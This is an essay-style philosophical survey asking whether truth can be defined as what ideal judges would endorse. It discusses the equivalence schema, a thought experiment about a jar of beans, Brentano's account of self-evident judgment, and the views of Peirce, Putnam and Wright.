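# Can truth be defined by what ideal judges would approve?

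## What would it mean to define truth by the approval of ideal judges?

Philosophers who ask what truth is want to know what it takes for a claim to be true, whether the claim concerns snow, prime numbers or last year's harvest. One long-standing answer looks to the people who judge such claims. Actual judges make mistakes, so the answer appeals to judges with better information, more time and clearer heads than anybody has. As a formula:

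*p* is true if and only if ideal judges, under ideal conditions, would endorse *p*.

The letter *p* stands for any claim, and "approval formula" is the name used here for the whole definition. The formula is one of the epistemic theories of truth, which explain truth through justification, knowledge, evidence or agreement. According to Engel's *Truth*, these theories all hold that something is true if and only if it satisfies some epistemic condition, meaning one that concerns whether belief in it is justified, warranted or rational.

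The formula does not specify who judges, under what conditions, or what counts as endorsement, and philosophers have answered these questions very differently. Künne (2003), in *Conceptions of Truth*, lists eight versions, beginning with Franz Brentano's appeal to judgments that are evident to the person judging. For the American pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce, the judges are all who investigate, the condition is that they investigate long enough, and endorsement is the belief they end up sharing. Hilary Putnam's version names no judge and asks whether it would be rational to accept the claim if conditions for knowing were good enough. Crispin Wright, who offered his version only as something to explore, requires that some accessible state of information warrant the claim and that the warrant survive any addition to or improvement of that information.

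Endorsement, in all of these, is a verdict on a claim and leaves the speaker out of account. A witness who honestly misremembers the colour of a car is truthful and says something false. A liar with a bad memory may say something true by accident. In everyday talk the two run together. Oktar, Handley-Miner and colleagues, in *Intuitive Theories of Truth*, describe work in which people reached opposite verdicts on the truth of a statement depending on whether its source meant to deceive or to inform, although they knew exactly how accurate the statement was. One explanation they offer is that people hesitate to call a deceptive statement true for fear of misleading others. If "endorse" meant "be willing to pass on", then, even perfectly informed judges might withhold endorsement from a true claim. (An output need not have a sincere speaker behind it at all; of an AI system's answer, "truthful"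 can mean simply that it states no falsehood, whatever the system may or may not believe.)

### The equivalence schema

Any account of truth has to fit a principle so plain that it looks empty:

The claim that *p* is true if and only if *p*.

According to the equivalence schema, the claim that p is true if and only if p. For example, the claim that snow is white is true if and only if snow is white. Philosophers usually set aside the few instances that lead to paradox, such as the one for the claim "This claim is not true." Horwich (1998), in *Truth*, counts the idea that each proposition specifies its own condition for being true among the very few points on which most people could agree. W. V. Quine made the same point about sentences: "By calling the sentence true, we call snow white" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Deflationary Theory of Truth*).

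Realism about truth is the view that a claim's truth does not in general depend on what anyone would judge. Deflationism is the view that the equivalence schema is all, or nearly all, there is to say about truth. Deflationists therefore reject both the approval formula and its traditional rivals as accounts of what truth is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021), they think all such accounts mistakenly assume that truth has a nature to be found.

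The snow example contains no judges, and some philosophers have thought this enough to sink every epistemic theory. Künne examines two such attempts, by William Alston and David Lewis. With the approval formula as the target, Lewis's argument runs:

1. It is true that cats purr if and only if cats purr.
2. It is true that cats purr if and only if ideal judges would endorse that cats purr.
3. So cats purr if and only if ideal judges would endorse that cats purr.

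The first two lines are supposed to be knowable without observing cats or judges. Lewis took it as obvious that the conclusion is not knowable this way, so one of the premises must be rejected. Alston argued for a similar verdict on the grounds that "sugar is sweet" is about a foodstuff and mentions nobody's knowledge, so no conceptual truth can tie it to what anyone could know. Künne replies with an example from geometry. A triangle has three equal angles if and only if it has three equal sides. The first half doesn't mention sides, yet one can prove the whole statement without measuring anything. Künne finds the conclusion about cats as implausible as Alston and Lewis do, but he denies that the schema alone refutes it. That seems right, so the approval formula needs to be tested case by case.

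### Why look to judges at all?

The schema mentions snow but not the people who judge its color. The motive for bringing in judges is a worry about checking. When a person looks at some snow to find out whether it is true that snow is white, she gets another judgment. She can compare that with further judgments, her own or other people's, but never with the unjudged world. If truth consists in a match between judgment and world, as the correspondence theory holds, nobody seems able to inspect the match. Russell, in *What Is Truth?*, describes how this worry leads to a search for a definition that does not "consist in relation to something wholly outside belief". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006), Peirce had a related complaint: he did not reject correspondence outright but thought that it supplied a merely "nominal" definition, unconnected to the practical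 matters of experience, belief and doubt.

Defining truth by the approval of ideal judges has some merit. Tolley (2012), in *Idealism and the Question of Truth*, calls truth "Janus-faced": what is true is true whether we like it or not, yet truth is also the standard that thinkers try to meet when they believe or assert something. The approval definition starts from that standard and is meant to explain why truth doesn't depend on what we like. It is less clear whether this definition is more usable, because we cannot consult ideal judges and have to rely on our own judgments to work out what they would endorse. That reliance was the original worry, and it concerns how people find out what is true, which may be a different matter from what truth is.

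### Coincidence, criterion and definition

A person who accepts the approval formula may be making any of three claims.

The weakest claim is that approval and truth always coincide, so that ideal judges would endorse all the true claims and no others. "If and only if" guarantees no more than this. In one of Künne's examples, every vertebrate with a heart has a liver and vice versa, but nobody explains having a heart by having a liver. Even when two things necessarily coincide, neither need explain the other. Künne cites Bernard Bolzano, who held that an omniscient God knows every truth, so that strictly speaking no truths are unknown, but who still denied that being known is any part of what it is to be true.

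Someone may instead claim that approval is a criterion of truth, a test for finding out which claims are true. Engel compares a criterion to a library catalogue. Readers can use the catalogue to check whether the library has a book, but "the book is in the library" does not mean that the book is in the catalogue. Descartes also distinguished his test of truth from his definition. His test was the clarity and distinctness of an idea, while his official definition of truth was the agreement of ideas with things. The idealist Joachim, in *Coherence Theory of Truth*, set criteria aside because he wanted to know what truth is, and a criterion is "something other than the truth itself".

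The most ambitious claim is that truth consists in the approval of ideal judges. Only this claim offers a reductive definition, which explains a notion without relying on that notion. Circularity is therefore a fault in the definition, but it need not be one when approval is used only as a test of truth. Librarians compile a catalogue from the books on the shelves, for example, and readers can still use it to check what the library holds.

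The American idealist Brand Blanshard argued that if coherence with a set of beliefs is the test of truth, truth must also consist in coherence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, he reasoned that if truth consisted in correspondence to objective facts, nothing would guarantee that coherent beliefs match those facts, so coherence would not be a test of truth. Since he held that coherence is the test, he concluded that truth does not consist in correspondence. One could make the same argument with the approval of ideal judges in place of coherence. But the argument requires a test that never fails, and a test can be worth using even if it sometimes fails, just as a catalogue with a few errors is still worth using.

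### A jar of beans

Consider the claim that a sealed jar contains an even number of dried beans. The number is either odd or even, and nothing else about the case is controversial.

Suppose first that the judges may count. They open the jar and take the beans out in pairs. If none is left over, they endorse the claim that the number of beans is even. Otherwise they endorse its negation. The approval formula then gives the same answer as arithmetic. This agreement does not favour the definition over the more modest claims, because a realist also expects careful counters to get the number right.

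Now suppose that the judges may only look at the heap of beans through the glass. Good judges will not guess whether the number of beans is even or odd, so they will endorse neither claim. By the formula, then, neither claim is true. But by the equivalence schema, if it is not true that the number is even, then it is not even, and the same holds for odd. The number would therefore be neither even nor odd, which is impossible for a whole number.

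The fault is a general one. From the schema it follows that

it is not true that *p* if and only if it is true that not-*p*.

Put ideal endorsement in the place of truth and this becomes

ideal judges would not endorse *p* if and only if they would endorse not-*p*,

which is false whenever the judges stay silent. Engel makes the point with the Loch Ness monster: having no evidence that it exists is not the same as having evidence that it does not. Some philosophers, Michael Dummett foremost, respond by giving up bivalence, the principle that every claim is either true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the cost with the claim that there is uranium in some region of the universe too distant for anyone ever to inspect, which a verificationist has no reason to call either true or false. Giving up bivalence is not enough by itself, though. The judges' silence on both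 claims still yields, by way of the schema, that the number is not even and also that it is not the case that it is not even. A defender of the formula would have to reinterpret "not" as well, or else say that judges who may only look are not yet in ideal conditions. For beans the second reply is surely the better one. Let them count.

Now suppose that the jar burned before anybody counted the beans, and that the ash preserves no trace of the number. Judges who examine it now can no more reach a verdict than the judges who could only look at the jar, and more time will not help them. The defender has to appeal to the verdict ideal judges would have reached if they had counted the beans before the fire. No doubt they would have reached one, but only the number of beans in the jar determines which of the two verdicts it would have been. The formula therefore gives a definite result only because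 there was already a definite number of beans. Künne uses a milder case, which he takes from G. E. Moore and embellishes. Moore idly counts the dots on the back of a card, burns the card and forgets the result. No later enquiry could recover the number of dots, but one person briefly knew it, whereas nobody ever knew the number of beans.

### Where truth can come back in

If the approval formula is meant as a reductive definition of truth, its right-hand side must not use the concept of truth. The jar example shows three places where that concept can enter unnoticed.

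One possible source of circularity is the description of the conditions. "Let them count" has to mean "let them count correctly", since a judge who loses a bean under the table has still counted, but got the wrong number. If "correctly" means "so as to arrive at the true number", the definition is circular. Künne makes the same objection to Peirce's appeal to investigation carried sufficiently far.

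The definition may also be circular because of the attitude it requires of the judge. Endorsing the claim that the number is even seems to mean taking that claim to be true, in which case "true" appears in its own definition. The logician Gottlob Frege thought this connection was unavoidable. In a passage that Künne discusses, he observes that nobody can recognise that a thing has a property without at the same time taking as true the thought that it has that property.

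Künne, however, makes a remark that gives the defender a possible reply. Taking Helen to be beautiful is believing that she is beautiful. In the same way, taking a claim to be true is believing that it is true, so the phrase "taking to be true" cannot explain what believing is. The defender can therefore start from belief. The judge's belief that the number is even is about beans, and describing it need not mention truth. Peirce held that believing something is being disposed to act in certain ways. The defender might add that beliefs are the states that help people get what they want, but Engel objects that actions succeed in this way only if the beliefs behind them are true. Assertion is no safer a starting point, at least on the much-disputed view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that an assertion by its nature presents its content as true, even when the speaker is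 lying. So the defender needs an account of endorsement that doesn't rely on truth, and it is not obvious that there is one.

The truth of a claim might instead consist in the fact that ideal judges would endorse it. Suppose they would endorse the claim that the number of beans is even. By the approval formula, it is true that they would endorse this claim if and only if ideal judges would endorse the claim that they would. The same question arises about that longer claim, and so on without end. A defender can avoid the regress by saying only that the judges would endorse the claim, without adding that this is true. The equivalence schema allows this. But then facts about what judges would endorse hold whether or not any judge passes a verdict on them, which is what a realist says about facts about beans. Anyone who accepts such a fact about absent judges and a burnt jar needs a reason to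 reject the simpler fact that the jar held an even number of beans.

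## Did Brentano explain truth through self-evident judgment?

Künne's list of epistemic theories begins with Franz Brentano (1838–1917), a German philosopher who taught Edmund Husserl. On the usual reading of his late work, the ideal judge must meet only one demanding condition, which is to judge with self-evidence, that is, with insight into the correctness of her own judgment. The publisher of Brentano's *The True and The Evident* (1966), the main English collection of his writings on the subject, presents him as defining the true in terms of the evident. Scholars dispute whether he meant to define truth at all, and the state of the texts makes the dispute harder to settle. According to Kriegel's *Franz Brentano*, Brentano hated preparing work for publication, his lecture on truth came out only after his death, and devoted students edited his manuscripts liberally.

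### What does a true denial correspond to?

Brentano gave the lecture "On the Concept of Truth" to the Vienna Philosophical Society on 27 March 1889. He began with Aristotle's observation that people call many things true, including friends, gold and judgments. Near the start of the lecture, translated into Polish as *O pojęciu prawdy* (1997), he compared "true" with "healthy". A body is healthy in the proper sense, while a complexion is called healthy only because it is a sign of bodily health, and a medicine only because it restores health. Similarly, Brentano held that people call other things true only because of some connection with true judgments.

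According to Aristotle, a judgment is true when the judge takes as combined what really is combined, or as separate what really is separate. Medieval philosophers condensed this into the slogan that truth is the agreement of thing and intellect. Brentano's main difficulty with the slogan concerns denials. To use his example, the judgment that there are no dragons is true, but there is no dragon for it to agree with, and nothing else in the world looks like a candidate. Some affirmations raise the same difficulty. One can truly judge that a certain king once lived, although he no longer exists, or that a certain figure is impossible, although an impossibility does not seem to be a thing.

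A defender of correspondence could supply the missing object by saying that the judgment about unicorns agrees with the non-existence of unicorns. Some interpreters believe that Brentano experimented with such objects. Brandl, in *Truth in Brentano*, thinks it uncharitable to suppose that he relied on them, because they help so little. Someone might judge, correctly, that there are no three-legged humans and, wrongly, that there are no three-legged tables. If every denial has a corresponding non-existence, the false judgment has one too, so agreement with such an object doesn't distinguish true judgments from false ones. The defender could add that only the non-existence of three-legged humans obtains, but "obtains" would then only mark the same distinction that "is true" already marked.

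Textor (2022), in *That's correct! Brentano on intuitive judgement*, finds a second argument in Brentano's *The Foundation and Construction of Ethics*. Suppose we define a judgment accepting an object as true if and only if the object exists. To apply this definition to the judgment that there are protons, we must first find out whether protons exist. To find that out, we must establish that the judgment "protons exist" is true, which requires applying the definition again, and so on without end.

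The regress is a problem for anyone who uses the definition as a test of truth, but less clearly for the definition itself. (Frege gave a more general argument of the same form against every definition of truth.) A physicist can discover by experiment that protons exist, without using the word "true". The equivalence schema then allows her to call the judgment that protons exist true without repeating her inquiry.

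In the lecture Brentano also attacked two contemporaries, Wilhelm Windelband and Christoph Sigwart, who wanted to define truth as agreement with a rule for thinking rather than with an object. On their view, a true judgment is one made in the way judgments ought to be made. Brentano replied that every judgment made blindly or on poor grounds would then be false, yet a prejudice, a frivolous guess or an opinion taken on authority can be true. Anyone who defines truth by the conduct of good judges, as Brentano himself did in his later years, has to allow that lucky guesses can be true.

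In 1889, Brentano replaced the correspondence definition of truth with one on which a judgment is true if it affirms the existence of something that exists or denies the existence of something that doesn't. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Franz Brentano (1838-1917)*, he saw no problem with a definition of truth that seems trivial.

### Self-evident and blind judgments

The later account depends on an unusual view of judgment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brentano's Theory of Judgement* (2000), Brentano held that to judge is to accept or reject an object. Someone who judges that some trees are red accepts a red tree, and someone who judges that all swans are white rejects a swan that is not white. Every judgment has an object and a "quality", which is either acceptance or rejection. Most philosophers now think of a judgment instead as an attitude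 to a proposition, such as the proposition that some trees are red.

With these materials Brentano could explain truth in two steps. In a manuscript that its editors date to 1914 or later, he wrote that "a true judgement" means "originally as much as a self-evident judgment". He then added a secondary sense for judgments that are not self-evident. Put together:

- A judgment is true in the primary sense if it is self-evident.
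- A blind judgment is true in the derived sense if it has the same object and the same quality as the judgment of someone who judged the matter with self-evidence.

In a letter of 1916, Brentano also required the two judgments to match in time and modality, so accepting a past king is not the same as accepting a present one. The pattern is the same as with "healthy", which he had found to have one central use and others that depend on it.

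The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example. John is happy and is aware of it. He accepts his present happiness with self-evidence, so his judgment is true in the primary sense. A friend sees him smiling and also judges that he is happy. She may have good reasons, but she cannot look into his mind, so her judgment is blind. It is true in the derived sense because she accepts the same object John does, his present happiness. If she had judged that he was not happy, she would have rejected what he accepts with self-evidence, and her judgment would have been false.

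Denials work in the same way. A pupil who rejects round squares only because his teacher does is judging blindly. Someone who grasps what "round" and "square" mean sees that nothing could be both, and rejects round squares with self-evidence. The pupil's judgment is true because it has the same object and quality as the self-evident one. The denial doesn't have to agree with anything in the world, since the only agreement required is between the two judgments. A lucky guess is also true, though poorly judged, because it matches what a person with insight would judge.

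### What can anyone judge with self-evidence?

Brentano held that very few judgments are self-evident. He recognised two sources of self-evidence. One is inner perception, a person's awareness of her own present mental acts. The other is insight into axioms, judgments that nobody can deny without obvious contradiction, such as the judgment that two is not identical with one. Van der Schaar, in *Evidence and the Law of Excluded Middle*, adds that inference can also pass on self-evidence if each step is itself evident. Otherwise most arithmetical judgments would count as "blind", Brentano's term for judgments that lack self-evidence.

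Brentano trusted inner perception because he thought it leaves no gap between the act of judging and what is judged. For him, hearing a note and being aware of hearing it are a single mental act, which has both the note and itself as objects. A sailor who takes a cloud for land misinterprets his visual experience, but he is right that he is having an experience as of land.

Judgments based on sight, hearing or memory are blind because they go beyond the current mental act. People trust their senses and memory by natural impulse, and often rightly. Someone who reads off a calculator that 78 + 12 = 90 is also right, but in Textor's account of Brentano her judgment is still blind, because nothing in it shows her that it is correct.

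Brentano denied that self-evidence is a strong feeling of certainty, because people hold their prejudices with just as much confidence. According to van der Schaar, he also denied that self-evidence comes in degrees, and he held that if one person judges something with self-evidence, not even an omnipotent God could make someone else judge the opposite with self-evidence. Two people can, however, feel equally certain of opposite things. When Husserl accused him of psychologism, the mistake of turning logic into a branch of psychology, Brentano replied that the charge really concerns subjectivism and that self-evidence is not a subjective feeling.

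Brentano did not define self-evidence. He thought that people learn what it is by making self-evident judgments and comparing them with blind ones, much as they learn what red is by seeing red things. At the end of the 1889 lecture he said that his explanation of truth would mean nothing to someone who lacked the relevant experience. Leaving self-evidence undefined is legitimate, since every chain of definitions has to stop somewhere. A definition of truth that stopped at self-evidence would be reductive as long as one could understand self-evidence without already understanding truth.

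Van der Schaar finds a tension in Brentano's notion of self-evidence and traces it to his search for certainty. Brentano wanted self-evidence to guarantee truth, and he also wanted the judge to be able to recognise it from her own point of view. But for any judgment that strikes her as self-evident, she can ask whether it really is. The self-evidence she can recognise may therefore not guarantee truth, and she may be unable to tell when she has the kind that does.

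Textor's reconstruction deals with part of this problem by treating a self-evident judgment as itself the judge's knowledge that it is the right one to make. This avoids a regress in which the judge needs a second act to see that the judgment was correct, a third to confirm the second, and so on. But the reconstruction does not help a judge who only seems to have this insight, which matters for the approval formula because such a judge may endorse something false.

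### How would a self-evident judge answer?

Brandl's statement of the circularity objection starts from a question whose answer nobody yet knows, such as whether 2,021 is a prime number. According to the definition, the judgment that it is prime is true if someone who judged the matter with self-evidence would accept it. We have no report from this judge, so we have to look for divisors ourselves. We know that she would reject the judgment only once we find that 43 × 47 = 2,021. We therefore had to settle whether *p* before we could learn how the judge would answer the question "*p*?". Brandl infers that the question "Is *p* true?" is more basic than the question about the judge, so a definition of truth that mentions the judge's answer is circular.

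In John's case we can ask him, without any prior opinion about whether he is happy. The objection therefore applies only where no judge with self-evidence is available, as Brandl's wording allows. Even there, it mainly shows how people find things out. Even if truth did consist in a judge's verdict, we might have to factor 2,021 before we could predict her verdict. Similarly, someone may have to do a sum herself to know which number a calculator will display, but it doesn't follow that the notion of a display depends on arithmetic.

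Brandl has a further reason, though. On a realist view, a blind judgment would agree with a self-evident one because it is true, rather than being true because it agrees. Keeping the definition would mean reversing this order, and Brandl finds it hard to believe that Brentano wanted to do that. Every defender of the approval formula has to consider the same reversal. Brandl names Künne among the commentators who have found serious problems in Brentano's account when they read it as a definition.

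A more specific problem is that the definition relies on a guarantee of truth already built into self-evidence. It depends on how someone *would* judge if she judged with self-evidence. This settles her answer about whether 2,021 is prime only because self-evidence excludes error, so she could not judge with self-evidence that it is. If "self-evident" meant only "clear and compelling to the judge", she might give either answer. Brentano can reply that the guarantee is a feature of self-evidence but not part of the concept, just as having three equal angles is not part of the concept of a triangle with three equal sides. But he then needs an account of self-evidence that makes the guarantee intelligible, and examples alone do not provide one.

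### The lottery and the diamond

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a lottery case to show how far Brentano's two sources of self-evidence fall short. Jack has won the lottery. The organisers can confirm it, and nobody doubts them, but they rely on printed numbers, records and their eyes, all of which give blind judgments. John can judge with self-evidence that he is happy, but nobody can judge with self-evidence that Jack has won. The same is true of almost everything people say about the world around them.

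Christian von Ehrenfels, one of Brentano's students, asked about a diamond weighing 100 kilograms. Either there is one somewhere or there isn't, but it may be impossible in principle for anyone to accept or reject such a diamond with self-evidence, or to infer the answer from self-evident judgments by evident steps. If so, the two-part definition makes neither judgment true. The beans behind glass raise the same difficulty, except that opening the jar would not help here, since counting beans by eye also yields only blind judgments. More time and better instruments would not help either, since even a telescope only extends sight, and judgments based on sight are blind in Brentano's sense.

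Van der Schaar examines how this account affects the law of excluded middle, which Brentano states as the claim that two contradictory judgments cannot both be incorrect. If a judgment is incorrect when nobody could make it with self-evidence, then accepting the diamond and rejecting it would both be incorrect, which breaks the law. If a judgment is instead false when it contradicts a self-evident one, as Brentano also wrote, then neither judgment is false, but neither is true. Brentano can avoid both results by assuming that a judgment is incorrect exactly when the opposite judgment is correct, but van der Schaar points out that this assumption already contains a form of the law.

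She compares him with Per Martin-Löf, a present-day intuitionist who ties mathematical truth to proof. Martin-Löf holds that there is no proposition that can neither be known to be true nor be known to be false. He does not conclude that there is a method for deciding every proposition, and nobody has one for Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. His position is reasonable in mathematics, because an intuitionist counts a demonstration that *p* can have no proof as a proof that not-*p*. The corresponding step is plainly bad for diamonds, because the fact that nobody could see with self-evidence that the diamond exists does not imply that there is no diamond.

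Perhaps the judge need not be human. According to van der Schaar, Brentano's early writings presuppose an ideal judge without human limits, and God makes every correct judgment with self-evidence. That would account for the lottery and diamond examples. But it is unclear how God's judgment about a diamond could be self-evident in Brentano's sense, which requires that the act of judging and its object be the same. A creator might be able to infer that the diamond exists from an inner perception of having willed it. Even so, people who have no view about God seem to understand what it would take for the claim about the diamond to be true.

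In his later writings, Brentano made the ideal judge more like us. The judge has better resources than we have but knows things in the way a human being does. In van der Schaar's words, such a judge "must potentially be one of us". She sees good reasons for this, since Brentano wanted people to be able to find out whether a judgment is true, and a judge with a wholly alien kind of insight would not help them do that. But a judge who is potentially one of us has only inner perception, axioms and inference to work with, and so cannot judge with self-evidence whether Jack won.

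A defender might reply that, although no human being can judge with self-evidence about Jack's ticket, someone who did would accept that he had won. That may be true, but Brentano's own theory rules out such a judgment. And, as with the burnt jar, only the fact that Jack won determines what her verdict would be.

### Did Brentano intend a definition?

Brandl argues that he did not. Charles Parsons had suggested that the early Brentano anticipated deflationism, and Brandl extends the claim to Brentano's later years in *Was Brentano an Early Deflationist about Truth?* His reading centers on the plain principle from the 1889 lecture, which mentions neither correspondence nor self-evidence. The principle is as general as the equivalence schema only if every judgment amounts to accepting or rejecting objects, which Brandl admits is a large concession.

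On this reading, Brentano used self-evidence to explain how people come to have the concept of truth. He thought that all concepts arise from experience. People form the concept of infinite space, for example, from experiences of the things around them and the structure they notice in those experiences, but nobody would conclude that infinite space consists of them. Likewise, a person may need to have made self-evident judgments to understand the word "true", even though the truth of a judgment about Jack's ticket has nothing to do with self-evidence. So neither the circularity nor the diamond example is a problem for Brentano's account.

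A manuscript of March 1915 provides good evidence for Brandl's view. In it, Brentano took the old slogan about thing and intellect to mean that whoever judges that a thing exists, or will exist, or is impossible, judges truly provided that it does exist, or will exist, or is impossible. The manuscript with the two-part definition is harder to reconcile with Brandl's view. The word "originally" may well concern the origin of the concept. But Brentano also used a comparison with self-evident judgment to specify when people call a blind judgment true. A deflationist does not need that comparison, since he can already say that the blind judgment is true if the thing it accepts exists.

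Textor also doubts that Brentano offered a definition, but for a different reason. He thinks Brentano's basic notion was correctness, which is distinct from truth and comes before it. Many kinds of action can be correct, such as pronouncing a name or drawing an inference. A child who sorts a piece of chalk with the stones rather than the water has some sense of doing what she ought to do, even if she can't say why. To judge correctly is to take the attitude to an object that one ought to take. A person acquires the concept of correctness by making self-evident judgments, comparing them with blind judgments of the same content, and noticing what they share. By reflecting on this concept, she can then form the thought that some objects deserve acceptance, which Textor takes to be Brentano's concept of truth. G. E. Moore, who reviewed Brentano in 1903, praised the definition as objective because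 it makes a thing true if it is right to believe it, just as a thing is good if it is right to love it.

If Textor is right, the plain principle that Brandl relies on implicitly appeals to correctness. Brentano held that the concept of existence also comes from reflection on judgment, and that to exist is to deserve acceptance. The right-hand side of "The judgment that protons exist is true if and only if protons exist" would then mean that it is correct to accept protons. Textor denies that this leads to idealism, because people are right to believe in protons only if there are protons. He claims only that the concept of correctness is prior to the concept of existence, which does not make protons depend on judgment.

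The answer depends on whether correctness really differs from truth, which a lucky guess can help test. An astrologer guesses that John is happy, and he is. In one sense she did not judge as she ought to have, because she had no good grounds. Van der Schaar usually takes correctness in this strict sense, so that for Brentano only judgments that amount to knowledge are correct, though she notes that his own usage varied. The strict sense differs from truth, but it excludes the guess, so a definition of truth based on it needs a further clause to cover true guesses. Textor allows blind judgments to be correct. Then the astrologer's judgment and John's own are both correct, and it is hard to say what they have in common except that both are true. In 1889, Brentano called the step from "judging truly" to "judging correctly" a mere tautology.

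Textor proposes that Brentano meant to give a criterion of truth rather than a definition. If someone has made a self-evident judgment, anyone who judges as she does judges truly. This is a sufficient condition for truth and doesn't cover cases in which nobody can judge with self-evidence, so the diamond is no counterexample. Textor supports this reading with Brentano's remark that truth belongs to the judgment of the person who judges correctly, which Textor takes to state only a sufficient condition. But van der Schaar quotes more of the German sentence, which continues with "that is" and explains that this person judges as someone would who judged with self-evidence. To most readers that will sound more like an account of what truth is than a test for it. Brentano's texts may not be consistent.

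### Husserl's alternative

Van der Schaar stays closer to the wording of the late manuscripts. She takes them to mean that a judgment is true if it is *possible* for someone to make it with self-evidence. Without the word "possible", the pupil's rejection of round squares would become true on the day somebody first understood why there are none. She also thinks some idealisation is needed, because otherwise what is knowable would change with every new instrument.

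Husserl accepted the link between truth and possible self-evidence but drew a different conclusion from it. In the first volume of his *Logical Investigations*, he granted that a claim is true if and only if someone could in principle judge with self-evidence that things are so, whatever the limits of actual minds. But he held that the two sides of this equivalence differ in meaning. The claim that 2,021 is not prime is about a number, not about anyone's judging. In the terms introduced earlier, Husserl asserted that truth and possible self-evidence coincide but denied that truth consists in possible self-evidence. Textor reports that Husserl also explained correctness by truth, so that to judge correctly that *p* is to judge that *p* when it is true that *p*. Husserl could then describe self-evidence as an immediate awareness of truth without circularity, because he wasn't using it to define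 truth.

Dropping the definition does not remove the problem of the diamond. If there are truths that nobody could judge with self-evidence, the equivalence fails too, and Husserl needs a very generous sense of "possible" to prevent this. Other students of Brentano widened the notion of self-evidence. Alexius Meinong argued that memories have a "conjectural" self-evidence. On his view, a person who remembers seeing a cat is aware of being entitled to her judgment, although she could be mistaken. Carl Stumpf extended immediate self-evidence to perception of the outside world. With such additions, the organisers of the lottery could reach the right kind of verdict about Jack. But Brentano had excluded memory because it is fallible, and a judge can have Meinong's kind of self-evidence and still be wrong.

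## Is truth what ideal inquiry would justify?

Brentano required a single self-evident judgment to rule out error for good. Peirce, Putnam and Wright let their judges rely on sight, memory and testimony, all of which can mislead, as long as further inquiry would correct the mistakes. Roughly, a claim is true if inquiry would justify it and go on justifying it. The claim that Jack won the lottery easily counts as true on this definition, as do most findings of history and science. But the definition depends on what inquiry would conclude, and on whether everyone would reach the same conclusion.

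### Peirce and the settled opinion

Peirce (1878), in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear*, identified the truth with "the opinion which is fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". In one of his examples, scientists estimate the speed of light in different ways, using the transits of Venus, the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, or the methods of Fizeau and Foucault. Their results may differ at first, but they converge as each scientist improves his method. Peirce thought that all scientific research converged like this, whatever the investigators first believed and whichever facts they chose to study.

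Peirce saw that this seems to make reality depend on what people think, but he replied that reality is independent of what you or I or any finite number of people think about it, though not of thought in general. For him, agreement matters only when inquiry produces it. People might stubbornly accept some arbitrary claim until humanity died out, but that would not make the claim true, because a later species with a talent for inquiry would reach a different opinion if it investigated for long enough.

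The word "fated" is stronger than the wording of most later versions. Wright (2000) points out in *Truth as Sort of Epistemic* that the view now called "Peircean" is conditional. On this view, the truth is what investigators *would* agree on if they could carry inquiry to an ideal limit, which may never happen. Wright is unsure whether Peirce ever clearly held this view, and the 1878 essay contains an obstacle to it. Peirce imagines a diamond that forms inside soft cotton and burns up before anything touches it. He sees nothing false in saying that hard things stay soft until something presses on them, because what would happen in circumstances that never arise is "not a question of fact". By the same reasoning, what inquiry would have shown about a question nobody investigated is not a question of fact either. Anyone who wants the conditional definition to give a definite answer about the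 burnt jar of beans therefore has to disagree with Peirce about the diamond.

Cheryl Misak thinks that Peirce was not defining truth. Legg (2014), in *Charles Peirce’s Limit Concept of Truth*, explains this reading through Peirce's three grades of clearness. With the first grade, a person can recognise hard things; with the second, she can define hardness, perhaps as the ability to resist pressure; with the third, she knows what to expect of a hard table, for example that her lunch will not fall through it. The correspondence theory defines truth, which gives the second grade of clearness. Peirce's remark about inquiry adds the third, because a person who calls a claim true commits herself to expecting that further inquiry will not overturn it. Liszka (2019), in *Peirce’s convergence theory of truth redux*, also treats the settling of opinion as a practical consequence of true claims.

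Misak's reading avoids the threat of circularity, because an account of what follows from a claim's being true can mention truth freely. Peirce's text gives her some support. He first defines the real as that whose characters do not depend on what anybody thinks they are, and he complains only that this definition does not make the idea perfectly clear. In one version of the essay he also calls the convergence of opinion a "great hope", which fits an account of what inquirers commit themselves to better than "great law", the wording in the version Wright quotes.

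Peirce's general rule for making ideas clear, however, supports defining truth in terms of inquiry. According to *How to Make Our Ideas Clear*, our conception of a thing's practical effects "is the whole of our conception of the object". If so, when we call a claim true, we mean only that we expect inquiry not to overturn it, and any other definition would add little. Misak's position is easier to defend, but it doesn't explain what truth consists in. A realist could accept it, because she also expects true claims to survive careful inquiry.

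Other critics doubt that inquiry has an end. Richard Rorty objected that there can be no ideal audience whose approval would guarantee truth, any more than there can be a largest integer. Legg replies that "the end of inquiry" means its goal rather than a time when it stops. Peirce's view requires every question to be answered at some time, but not all of them by any one time, just as every passenger on a bus can get off at some stop without all getting off at the same one. Legg also points out that an endless process can have a definite result, as when mathematicians calculate the decimals of π.

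The comparison with π assumes that inquiry converges on a single answer, which is hard to show for inquiry in general. Mathematicians can prove that their calculations of π approach a single number, but some other infinite series swing back and forth forever. W. V. Quine complained that "nearer than" is defined for numbers but not for theories. Legg answers that one theory is nearer to the truth than another if it differs only by adding a hypothesis that successfully predicts something new. By this definition a single line of inquiry can make progress, but it doesn't follow that two lines of inquiry will converge.

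### Putnam and the frictionless plane

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam began as a realist who thought of truth as correspondence. One reason he changed his mind was an argument from mathematical logic, set out in *What is «true» in internal realism?* (Medina 1996). Imagine a theory that fits all possible observations and meets every standard by which people judge theories. An interpretation of the theory assigns objects to its terms. Given one interpretation that makes the theory true, a logician can exchange the objects one for one with others and reassign the terms to match, and the same sentences will still come out true. There are therefore too many correspondences between words and things for any one of them to be what truth consists in. Since an ideal theory comes out true on all the interpretations that fit our standards, Putnam concluded that it makes no sense to suppose that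 it is false.

Medina objects that this argument counts at most against the view that truth is a unique correspondence. A deflationist who explains "true" through the equivalence schema does not appeal to correspondence, and can still say that our best-justified beliefs may be false. Putnam concluded instead that truth must have something to do with justification.

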